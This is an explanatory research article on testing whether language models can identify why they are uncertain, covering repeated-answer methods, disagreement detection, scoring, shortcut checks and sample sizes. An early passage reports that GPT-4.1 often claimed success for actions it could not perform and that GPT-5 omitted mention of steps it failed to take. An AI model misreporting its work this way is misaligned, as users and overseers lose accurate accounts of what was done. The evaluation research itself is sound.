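On 32% of the ambiguous tasks, GPT-5 succeeded in some runs and failed in others, so a single run is weak evidence of what it can diagnose. Kirmayr and colleagues examined tasks on which GPT-5's results varied and attributed about 90% of the failures on ambiguous requests to premature action. GPT-5 often guessed, or asked the driver, before checking the information it already had.

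An assistant can make the right diagnosis and still fail the task, because it must also follow the policies, use its tools correctly and leave the car in the right state. GPT-5 did all this consistently in only 66% of the ordinary tasks. Mistakes by the simulated driver can also cause failures. In a separate check with five runs per task, they were the only reason GPT-5 missed a perfect record on four of the 50 ambiguous tasks.

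A model can admit a limit without identifying its cause. "I can't find routes to Paris" is an acceptable reply whether the route tool is missing or returned no data, although in the second case another source might supply the data. Some failures were hard to see from the conversation. GPT-4.1 often reported success for actions it couldn't perform. GPT-5 more often didn't mention that it had been unable to take a step, such as the weather check that the policy requires before opening the sunroof.

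### Reading the disagreement between repeated answers

The third method works even if the model never mentions uncertainty. Nan and colleagues, in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, collected ten answers to each question and kept the questions on which the answers varied most. A second model, usually OpenAI's o1-mini, then read the answers and classified the cause of the variation as question ambiguity, a knowledge gap or both.

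The explanations in the answers give clues about the source of uncertainty that a count of the answers would miss. Some responses to a question about who was prime minister of Canada in 1920 named Robert Borden and said he served until July, while others named Arthur Meighen and said he took office in July. These accounts of the history are consistent, so the difference came from how the responses interpreted "in 1920". On a question about a flashlight, by contrast, some answers treated the battery as a store of electrical energy and others as a store of chemical energy, which points to a gap in knowledge.

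To test the diagnoses, the researchers clarified each question, collected ten new answers and measured how far the uncertainty fell. The table shows the reductions.

| Questions | Model that answered | Diagnosed as ambiguity | Both | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Llama3-8B | 37.1% | 28.1% | 24.3% |
| AmbigQA | GPT-3.5 | 42.1% | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | Llama3-8B | 67.1% | 53.8% | 51.7% |
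| OpenBookQA (school science) | GPT-3.5 | 27.7% | 23.8% | 23.7% |

The order is right in every row, which suggests that the diagnoses contain some information. But clarification should do little for a knowledge gap, and here it removed up to half of the uncertainty, possibly in part because the researchers chose questions with unusually varied answers. The answers to some of those questions would probably vary less the second time even without a clarification. In the last row, the difference between ambiguity and a knowledge gap is only four percentage points. The averages don't show how many individual diagnoses were right, and Nan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no true labels to check them against.

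A second test used physics and chemistry questions. The second model named the missing knowledge, a web search found a passage about it, and the first model answered again. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 29.6% to 72.2% on physics and from 37.0% to 74.1% on chemistry. Llama3-8B gained only five or six points. Of 40 questions the researchers inspected by hand, the model still got 23 wrong after reading the passage, usually because of faulty logic or a mistake in a long calculation. These look like capability failures, but capability was not among the labels the second model could choose.

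In the shoe example, this method could show that some runs assumed a recent delivery and others an old one, which would point to the missing date. It would work less well for "unused", because runs that disagree about whether indoor wear counts as use can look the same whether the definition is in an unseen handbook or doesn't exist.

### When consistent answers hide the problem

Nan and colleagues diagnose only questions on which the answers vary, so they never examine a model that always settles on the same reading. The entropy cutoff is fairly strict. If the entropies are in bits, as one of their examples implies, a seven-to-three split between two answers falls just below it.

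For *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda and colleagues wrote 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single answer. Another accepts any of several answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out so much that nobody could answer it without clarification. The researchers then tested 16 ways of measuring confidence on five models.

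They scored each measure by how well it picked out the bad responses, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. For the incomplete questions, any response other than a request for clarification counted as bad. These are the averages for three of the measures:

| Measure | Single-answer questions | Several valid answers | Single-answer and incomplete questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gave its answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
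| Semantic Density, which combines probability with agreement between answers | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Confidence the model stated | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

The measures worked best when a lack of knowledge was the only problem. The other two columns are lower for opposite reasons. If a question has N equally good answers and the model divides its probability evenly among them, its measured uncertainty is log N, even though every answer is right. When a question is incomplete, the model tends to pick one interpretation and answer confidently. Models almost never asked for clarification, and their uncertainty was lower on these incomplete questions than on questions they got wrong.

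The same thing can happen with a disputed rule. A model that always takes "unused" to mean "never worn outdoors" will grant the refund every time, and its confidence won't reflect that some staff would refuse. Goloburda and colleagues didn't test reasoning models, which may detect more of these problems.

In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tested whether uncertainty scores could at least identify ambiguous questions. They used AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random ambiguous question above a random clear one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On AmbigQA, six uncertainty scores for Llama-3.1-8B each reached only 0.54 or 0.55. Simple classifiers using the model's internal activations reached 0.71 and 0.73, so the activations contained some information about ambiguity that the model's answers didn't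 reveal. On a small set of questions with conflicting evidence, which are closer to disputes, those classifiers reached only 0.49 and 0.60.

Another option is to compare interpretations without answering the question. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) point out that different readings can lead to the same answer. For example, the world's tallest building may be the same one whether you measure to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. Their method has a model list possible clarifications, groups those that mean the same thing and measures how varied the groups are. Its average AUROC for detecting ambiguity was 0.63, which is still weak but slightly better than the 0.61 of methods based on answers, and it needed far less computation. A related method in Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models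 via Shapley Values*, clarifies individual phrases to find which one causes the uncertainty. It might identify "unused" as the cause, but not whether the remedy is the handbook or head office.

### Detecting disagreement between people

Two studies from October 2026 tested whether a model's uncertainty can reveal where people disagree. Both concern content moderation, where a platform decides which comments to remove and which to send to a human reviewer.

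Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested an unnamed commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. The data were 142,658 online comments, each with the share of human raters who had called it toxic. Yadav wanted to identify the quarter of comments on which the raters were most divided. The obvious signal, how close the model's probability of toxicity is to 50%, did no better than chance (AUROC 0.46). For example, the model gave a 96% probability of toxicity to a sarcastic comment about someone's lack of a functioning brain, but only 59% of raters had called it toxic.

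Yadav also asked the model six narrower questions, including whether the comment was a threat, an insult or obscene. The average uncertainty over these six answers, which the paper calls "decomposition-spread", had an AUROC of 0.75. A comment can be clearly toxic by the model's overall answer but borderline on several of the narrower questions.

A different signal worked better when the aim was to avoid errors with high losses. Yadav's main example assigns a loss of 5 to leaving up a toxic comment, 1 to removing a harmless one and 0.5 to a human review. If half of the raters call a comment toxic, removing it has an expected loss of 0.5, the same as a review, so reviewing the most disputed comments has no benefit. If one rater in six calls it toxic, leaving it up and removing it both have an expected loss of about 0.83, and a review reduces that by 0.33. Choosing comments for review by the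 model's own confidence reduced losses, while choosing them by the spread over the six questions did about as well as choosing at random.

Choosing comments by the model's confidence worked here largely by accident. The model overestimates toxicity, and when its estimate is 50%, only about 24% of raters agree that the comment is toxic. Comments with estimates near 50% are therefore fairly close to the one-in-six point, where a review most reduces the penalty for errors. After Yadav corrected the probabilities, choosing the comments closest to 50% was slightly worse than choosing at random. A low penalty for errors is therefore not evidence that a system can identify disputed comments.

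The result for human disagreement is also limited. It depends on asking the right questions, since three others, about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targets a person, reached only 0.52. The original six also fell to 0.52 on a second dataset, about hate speech. On 435 comments that Yadav used to compare several models, the spread beat the commercial model's own confidence by only 0.61 to 0.56. For Perspective, Google's specialized toxicity classifier, the classifier's own confidence beat the spread, 0.75 to 0.68.

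Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, got a better result on 1,000 comments from the same hate-speech collection, though their sample and measure of disagreement differed. They created five agents by giving GPT-5.4 Nano five sets of instructions, each stressing one concern, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. Each agent decided whether to keep a comment and explained why. The researchers compared the decisions and measured how similar the explanations were. They expected people to disagree most where the agents gave similar reasons for opposite decisions.

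This combined signal reached an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the split in the agents' votes and 0.61 for one agent's stated confidence. The similarity of the reasons probably adds only a little. On a scale from 0 to 1, human disagreement averaged 0.81 where the agents gave similar reasons for different decisions, and 0.73 where their reasons also differed. The agents' instructions created much of their disagreement. At least two of the five dissented on 76% of the comments, and the method lost its advantage when all five received the same instructions.

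Neither method shows why people disagree. One commenter complained that "these people" had lost touch with reality and were destroying everything "we" had built. The agents focused on harm and community norms recommended removing the comment, while those focused on free expression and the law recommended keeping it. Human raters were divided too. Wawer and Chudziak note that this could be a conflict of values, but also that nobody knew who "these people" were. In the terms used for the shoe shop, a conflict of values would be close to an interpretive dispute, and the identity of "these people" would be a missing case fact.

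### A protocol that combines the methods

The best evidence comes from letting the model act before anyone mentions uncertainty, then asking about it:

1. **Answer freely.** Give the model the case and a way to message the customer, search the shop's documents and refer a question to head office. Ask it only to handle the request, and record what it does.
2. **Name the cause.** Ask, "Is anything stopping you from settling this case? If so, what?" Once the model has written its answer, show it a list of causes that includes "nothing" and lets it choose more than one.
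3. **Choose a remedy.** Ask what it would do next, whom it would contact and exactly what it would say. Then supply the reply and let it finish the case.

If the model starts a search or asks a question in the first step, the evaluator should copy the conversation before the results or answer arrive and ask the model in that copy what is causing its uncertainty. The original run can then continue undisturbed. After a search, the evaluator should ask again in a new copy, because the correct diagnosis may have changed.

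Comparing the steps shows where a failure occurs. For the "meaning disputed" version, some possible results are:

| Free answer | Named cause | Chosen remedy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants the refund | Nothing | None | The model missed the dispute |
| Grants the refund | Dispute | Head office | It can recognize the dispute when asked, but doesn't act on it unprompted |
| Asks the customer whether the shoes are unused | Dispute | Head office | It can name the cause, but used the wrong remedy in practice |
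| Refers the case to head office | Missing date | Head office | The referral was right, but the diagnosis was wrong |

The free answer can influence the later ones. A model may defend a refund it has already granted, or treat the follow-up question as a sign that it made a mistake. The evaluator should therefore ask the same follow-up in every version, including the settled one, and ask about the cause first in some separate runs. A large difference between the two orders would mean that the diagnosis depends on how the evaluator obtains it.

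Each version needs repeated runs. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) treats randomness in how a model generates its output as a separate source of uncertainty, so some variation in the answers may have nothing to do with the case. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, since a model that names the dispute 60% of the time will usually name it in four to eight of them. The evaluator will need many families for a precise estimate. The runs should also use several wordings and shuffle the order of the listed causes, since Liu and colleagues found that adding a few examples to the prompt could change a model's choices considerably.

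The free answers also show how much the model's decisions vary, without extra runs. If the model grants the refund in six runs and refuses it in four without ever naming a reason for doubt, the evaluator should read the explanations in those runs.

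## Scoring the diagnosis and ruling out shortcuts

After the runs, an evaluator has each model's free answer, the cause it named and the remedy it chose. These support four separate scores:

| Score | Cases covered | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Settled versions | The model decides the case correctly |
| Hesitation | All versions | It holds back on unsettled cases and decides settled ones |
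| Cause | Unsettled versions on which it held back | It names the real cause |
| Remedy | Unsettled versions | It takes the right step, with the right person or document |

Suppose one model hesitates in 50% of unsettled cases and names the right cause in 90% of those, while another hesitates in 90% and names the right cause in 50% of those. Both hesitate and name the right cause in 45% of unsettled cases, although the first is worse at detecting such cases and the second is worse at identifying the cause. The average score that Ren and colleagues report for UA-Bench combines these two abilities in a similar way.

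The cause score can be misleadingly high for a model that rarely hesitates. A model that hesitates on only five of 300 unsettled cases scores 100% if it names the right cause each time. The evaluator should therefore report how many cases each score covers. If a model never hesitates, its cause score is undefined. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* found that the scoring program for ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents, divided by zero when a category was empty. The corrected program marks such scores as undefined and gives no credit for a missing answer.

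It also matters which wrong diagnosis a model gives. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tests whether AI judges can tell if a chatbot used its information about a user appropriately. Judges picked the better of two responses 89.0% of the time, but that format can't show whether they confuse using too little information with using too much. A full table of correct diagnoses against the model's diagnoses would show this.

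### The habit behind an 85% recall

Imagine a test with 100 items for each cause, on which a model always names exactly one cause:

| True cause | Model: missing fact | Model: missing rule knowledge | Model: dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing case fact | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Missing rule knowledge | 15 | 25 | 60 |
| Interpretive dispute | 10 | 5 | 85 |

The model is right on 40 + 25 + 85 = 150 of the 300 items, or 50%. The F1 for each cause is twice the number of correct diagnoses, divided by the number of items with that cause plus the number of times the model named it:

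- Missing case fact: 80 ÷ (100 + 65) = 48.5%
- Missing rule knowledge: 50 ÷ (100 + 40) = 35.7%
- Interpretive dispute: 170 ÷ (100 + 195) = 57.6%

The mean F1 is 47.3%.

The model's best-looking result, its 85% recall on disputes, is misleading because the model also reports a dispute in 55% of the cases that don't have one (110 of 200). Only the 30-point gap between these rates is evidence that it can recognize a dispute. A model that always answers "dispute" has no gap, and its mean F1 is only 16.7% because it scores zero on the other two causes.

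The habit would lower precision further in a shop where disputes are rare. Suppose 1,000 unsettled cases include 50 disputes, with the rest split evenly between the other two causes. At the rates in the table, the model would send head office about 565 cases, of which about 43 would involve a real dispute. Precision would fall from 44% to under 8% with no change in the model.

### Requiring a whole family to be right

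Suppose the 300 items form 100 matched families, each with one version per cause. A stricter score counts a family only if the model diagnoses every version correctly. Gardner and colleagues scored their edited items this way. A model that always gives the same diagnosis gets only one version right in each family, so it scores zero. A model that reports a dispute whenever the word "unused" appears also scores zero, because the word is in all three versions. Random guessing would get all three versions right in one family in 27, or 3.7%.

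The model in the table has 50% accuracy, but that doesn't determine how many families it completes. It can complete at most 25, because it got only 25 of the missing-rule items right. If its correct answers were unrelated across versions, it would complete about 8.5 on average, and it could complete none.

Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, show how to interpret a family score alongside accuracy. They reanalyzed results from Gardner and colleagues' study, including two models that completed almost the same share of their pairs:

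| Task | Items correct | Pairs complete | Pairs expected if correct answers were scattered at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical parsing | 55.3% | 17.3% | About 31% |
| Reading comprehension | 40.1% | 17.6% | About 16% |

The parser completed far fewer pairs than expected from its accuracy. A model that gives both versions the same answer would produce this pattern, but the edited versions could also have produced it if they were harder.

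An all-or-nothing score becomes harsher as families grow. A model that is right on 90% of versions, with unrelated mistakes, gets every version right in only 53% of six-version families. *RAVEN-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about aerial video, also calculates the share of correct answers within each group and the square of that share, both of which give partial credit. On a three-version family, a model that always gives the same answer would get 33% for the share, 11% for the squared share, and zero for the all-or-nothing score. For source attribution, evaluators should report the all-or-nothing score first, with the plain share beside it.

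### Cases with two causes

When a case lacks both a delivery date and a definition, the evaluator can treat each cause as a separate yes-or-no question and calculate an F1 score for each. This gives partial credit to a model that finds only one of the two causes, but it also rewards a model that lists every cause. In the six-version shoe family, naming all three causes every time gives a mean F1 of 55.6%, higher than the model in the table achieved.

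The evaluator should also report how often the model names exactly the right set of causes. A model that lists every cause scores zero on this measure, because no version has all three. The remedy score should depend on the order of the steps where order matters, for example when the model should ask for the date before referring a dispute.

### When one mistake costs more than another

Asking the customer to settle a disputed rule is worse than searching the handbook unnecessarily, because the customer wants the refund. To reflect this, the evaluator can assign a penalty to each combination of true cause and chosen remedy, then average the penalties across cases.

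Suppose an unnecessary search costs 1, an unnecessary referral costs 2, and asking the customer what the rule means costs 5. If the model in the table always acts on its diagnosis, its mistakes cost:

- Missing case fact: 10 × 1 + 50 × 2 = 110
- Missing rule knowledge: 15 × 5 + 60 × 2 = 195
- Interpretive dispute: 10 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 55

The model's total penalty is 360, or 1.20 per case, which is slightly better than the 400 for referring every case to head office. But if the penalty for an unnecessary referral is only 1, the model's total is 250 and the total for referring every case is 200. The two totals are equal when that penalty is about 1.6. The shop should choose the penalties before anyone sees the results, and the evaluator should report whether reasonable changes to them would change the ranking.

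*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) examines a simpler scheme for multiple-choice tests. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 1/(N − 1), where N is the number of options. Blind guessing therefore earns nothing on average, but the scheme treats every wrong answer as equally bad. The evaluator should tell either all the models about the penalties or none of them, since a model that has been told about them may abstain more often.

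### Evidence that wording gives labels away

A model can score well without understanding a case if superficial features of the text predict the label. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, trained a classifier to predict whether a document answered a question, but showed it only the question. They compared it with systems that also read the document:

| Dataset | Always the commoner label | Question only | Question and document |
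|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 58.9% | 72.7% | 82.5% |
| TyDi QA | 58.2% | 70.2% | 79.4% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 50.0% | 63.0% | 94.1% |

On the first two datasets, the question alone accounts for more than half of the improvement over always giving the same answer. Some of the clues in the questions are legitimate. Of 50 Natural Questions items that both approaches classified correctly, 32% were obviously vague or invalid. Other clues are accidents of how people collected the questions, such as the phrase "which of the following" with no list of options.

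Lee and colleagues also tested a version of their ambiguity detector that used only the question's wording, without comparing possible answers. Its average F1 on QuireQA was 80.7%, compared with 85.6% for the full system. Conflict between answers, which was supposed to be the main signal, added only about five points.

The source of a question can also be a clue to whether it is answerable. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) introduced SelfAware, the dataset that supplies UA-Bench's unanswerable knowledge questions. SelfAware's unanswerable questions came from websites such as Quora, and its answerable ones from three existing question-answering datasets. The researchers chose answerable questions close in meaning to the unanswerable ones, which reduces differences in topic but may leave differences in style.

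Seo and colleagues object that SelfAware's labels also don't depend on what a model knows, so the dataset tests reading rather than self-knowledge. This objection matters for source attribution mainly when the test uses real laws, which some models may remember and others may not.

These concerns also apply to legal benchmarks. In *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on 19 benchmarks, including five LegalBench tasks. The classifiers used only words, word pairs or measures of readability, and predicted the answers fairly well on some benchmarks and no better than chance on others. Some language models did better on the items the classifiers got right, which suggests that the models used similar cues but doesn't prove it.

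### Six checks for shortcuts

| Check | What to do | Result that would invalidate the test |
|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | Score every possible fixed diagnosis | One of them does about as well as the tested models |
| Simple classifier | Train it on the words and length of some families, then test it on others | It predicts the cause well, and models succeed mainly where it does |
| Rule text removed | Delete the policy, definitions and contents pages from every version | A model can still recover the original labels that depended on them |
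| Paraphrases | Reword each case without changing its cause | Success depends on the original wording |
| Unseen domains | Add rules on other subjects, such as expenses or benefits | The score falls to near chance |
| New items | Write fresh families and keep them private | Models do much better on the public families, and difficulty doesn't explain it |

The constant-answer check should cover fixed positions as well as fixed labels. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tested voice agents on calls in which the words stayed the same but the sound changed the right action. Before Mangla shuffled the menu of actions, a policy of choosing the second action whenever the caller sounded "off" would have scored 0.977 out of 1. This is another reason to shuffle the list of causes.

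The classifier check can catch an easily overlooked flaw in the shoe family. "I paid for them by card" replaces the delivery date, so that sentence could signal that a fact is missing. The evaluator should vary the replacement sentences and include them in some versions that also give the date. Some trace of the cause must remain in the text for anyone to diagnose the case, so a classifier's success is a reason to investigate but doesn't by itself prove that the test is useless. Comparing models' scores on the items the classifier gets right with their scores on those it gets wrong, as Pacchiardi and colleagues did, helps show whether the shortcut matters.

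Removing all the rule text should make the settled, handbook-withheld and meaning-disputed versions identical. If a model can still match them to their original labels more often than chance, some other clue must remain, such as the name of a tool. Mangla's study shows why a baseline with missing information is useful, since the median score of 28 voice systems was 0.34, the same as that of a pipeline given a transcript but no audio.

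*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) measures consistency across paraphrases by dividing the number of times a model gives its most common answer by the number of wordings. If eight of ten wordings get the same diagnosis, the ratio is 0.8. A model that always gives the same diagnosis scores 1, even when the diagnosis is wrong, so the evaluator also has to check that it is correct.

The names of the options need a similar test. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding an "Unknown" option caused a 34.5% jump in abstention. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" changed the rate by an average of only 2.5 percentage points. An evaluator could add a meaningless cause to the list. If models choose it nearly as often as "interpretive dispute", then choosing "interpretive dispute" is weak evidence of a diagnosis.

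Success in one domain may not carry over to another. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) tested a classifier that found about 87% of unanswerable questions when its training and test questions came from the same dataset. Its performance fell by an average of 30.2% on datasets it hadn't seen. A high score on questions about shoe returns is therefore limited evidence of how well a model will do on questions about benefits claims.

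New items may also be harder than the old public ones, and the resulting drop in scores could look like memorization. Testing a model that predates both sets helps tell the two apart. If it scores equally well on both but a newer model does much better on the public set, the newer model may have memorized some of it.

The scoring program needs checking too, because its errors can look like a model's mistakes. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* found that LegalBench's scorer for tax calculations rejected every answer when the correct amount was zero, which made four of the 96 test cases impossible to pass. Running the gold answers through the scorer would have exposed this.

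*AusClinBench* (2026) tests models on Australian clinical policy with and without the relevant clause, and counts a reasoning failure when a model answers wrongly both times. When the researchers changed nine items from free text to multiple choice, these failures fell from 107 to 16. The models may have known the answers but worded them differently than expected, or the choices may have made the questions easier.

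### How many families a test needs

The versions in a family share a rule, a customer and most of their wording, so they are not independent evidence. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports how much the standard error grows when related questions are treated as a group. It was 1.88 times larger on a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages, and 3.05 times larger on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

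Suppose the model in the table answers each of its 300 items ten times and never changes its diagnosis. Treating all 3,000 answers as independent gives an accuracy of 50% with a 95% margin of error of only 1.8 points. To treat the family as the unit instead, the evaluator first averages the answers within each family. One pattern that fits the table is:

| Versions right | Families | Family average |
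|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 100% |
| 2 | 15 | 67% |
| 1 | 45 | 33% |
| 0 | 15 | 0% |

The standard deviation of these averages is about 34 points. Dividing by √100 gives a standard error of 3.4 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 6.7 points. The true accuracy could plausibly be from about 43% to 57%. Testing more families would narrow this range, but more runs would not, because this model's answers never vary from run to run.

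*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that the usual formula gives intervals that are too narrow for small tests. If a model completes all ten families in a test, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, while the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, runs from 72% to 100%. The Wilson interval suits the all-or-nothing score because each family contributes one pass or fail. For the 25 complete families out of 100 above, it runs from about 18% to 34%.

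The confidence interval for F1 needs a different method because F1 is not a simple proportion. *evalci* (2026), a software library, estimates it by repeatedly drawing whole groups at random and recalculating the score. Bowyer and colleagues found that resampling also gives intervals that are too narrow when the test is small, and they recommend Bayesian methods. *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 groups as a standard minimum for statistics that adjust for grouping, which is reasonable but doesn't guarantee a precise result.

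Comparing two models takes more families than detecting a crude habit. Both models should see the same ones, so that differences in difficulty largely cancel out. Miller's formula gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the usual 5% significance level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V ÷ d²

V is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a family. Suppose that for 30% of families, exactly one of the two models completes the family, and that their true family scores differ by 10 points. V is then about 0.29, and the test needs about 230 families. With 50 families, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 points, which is enough to identify a model that blames every rule but not to rank two good models.
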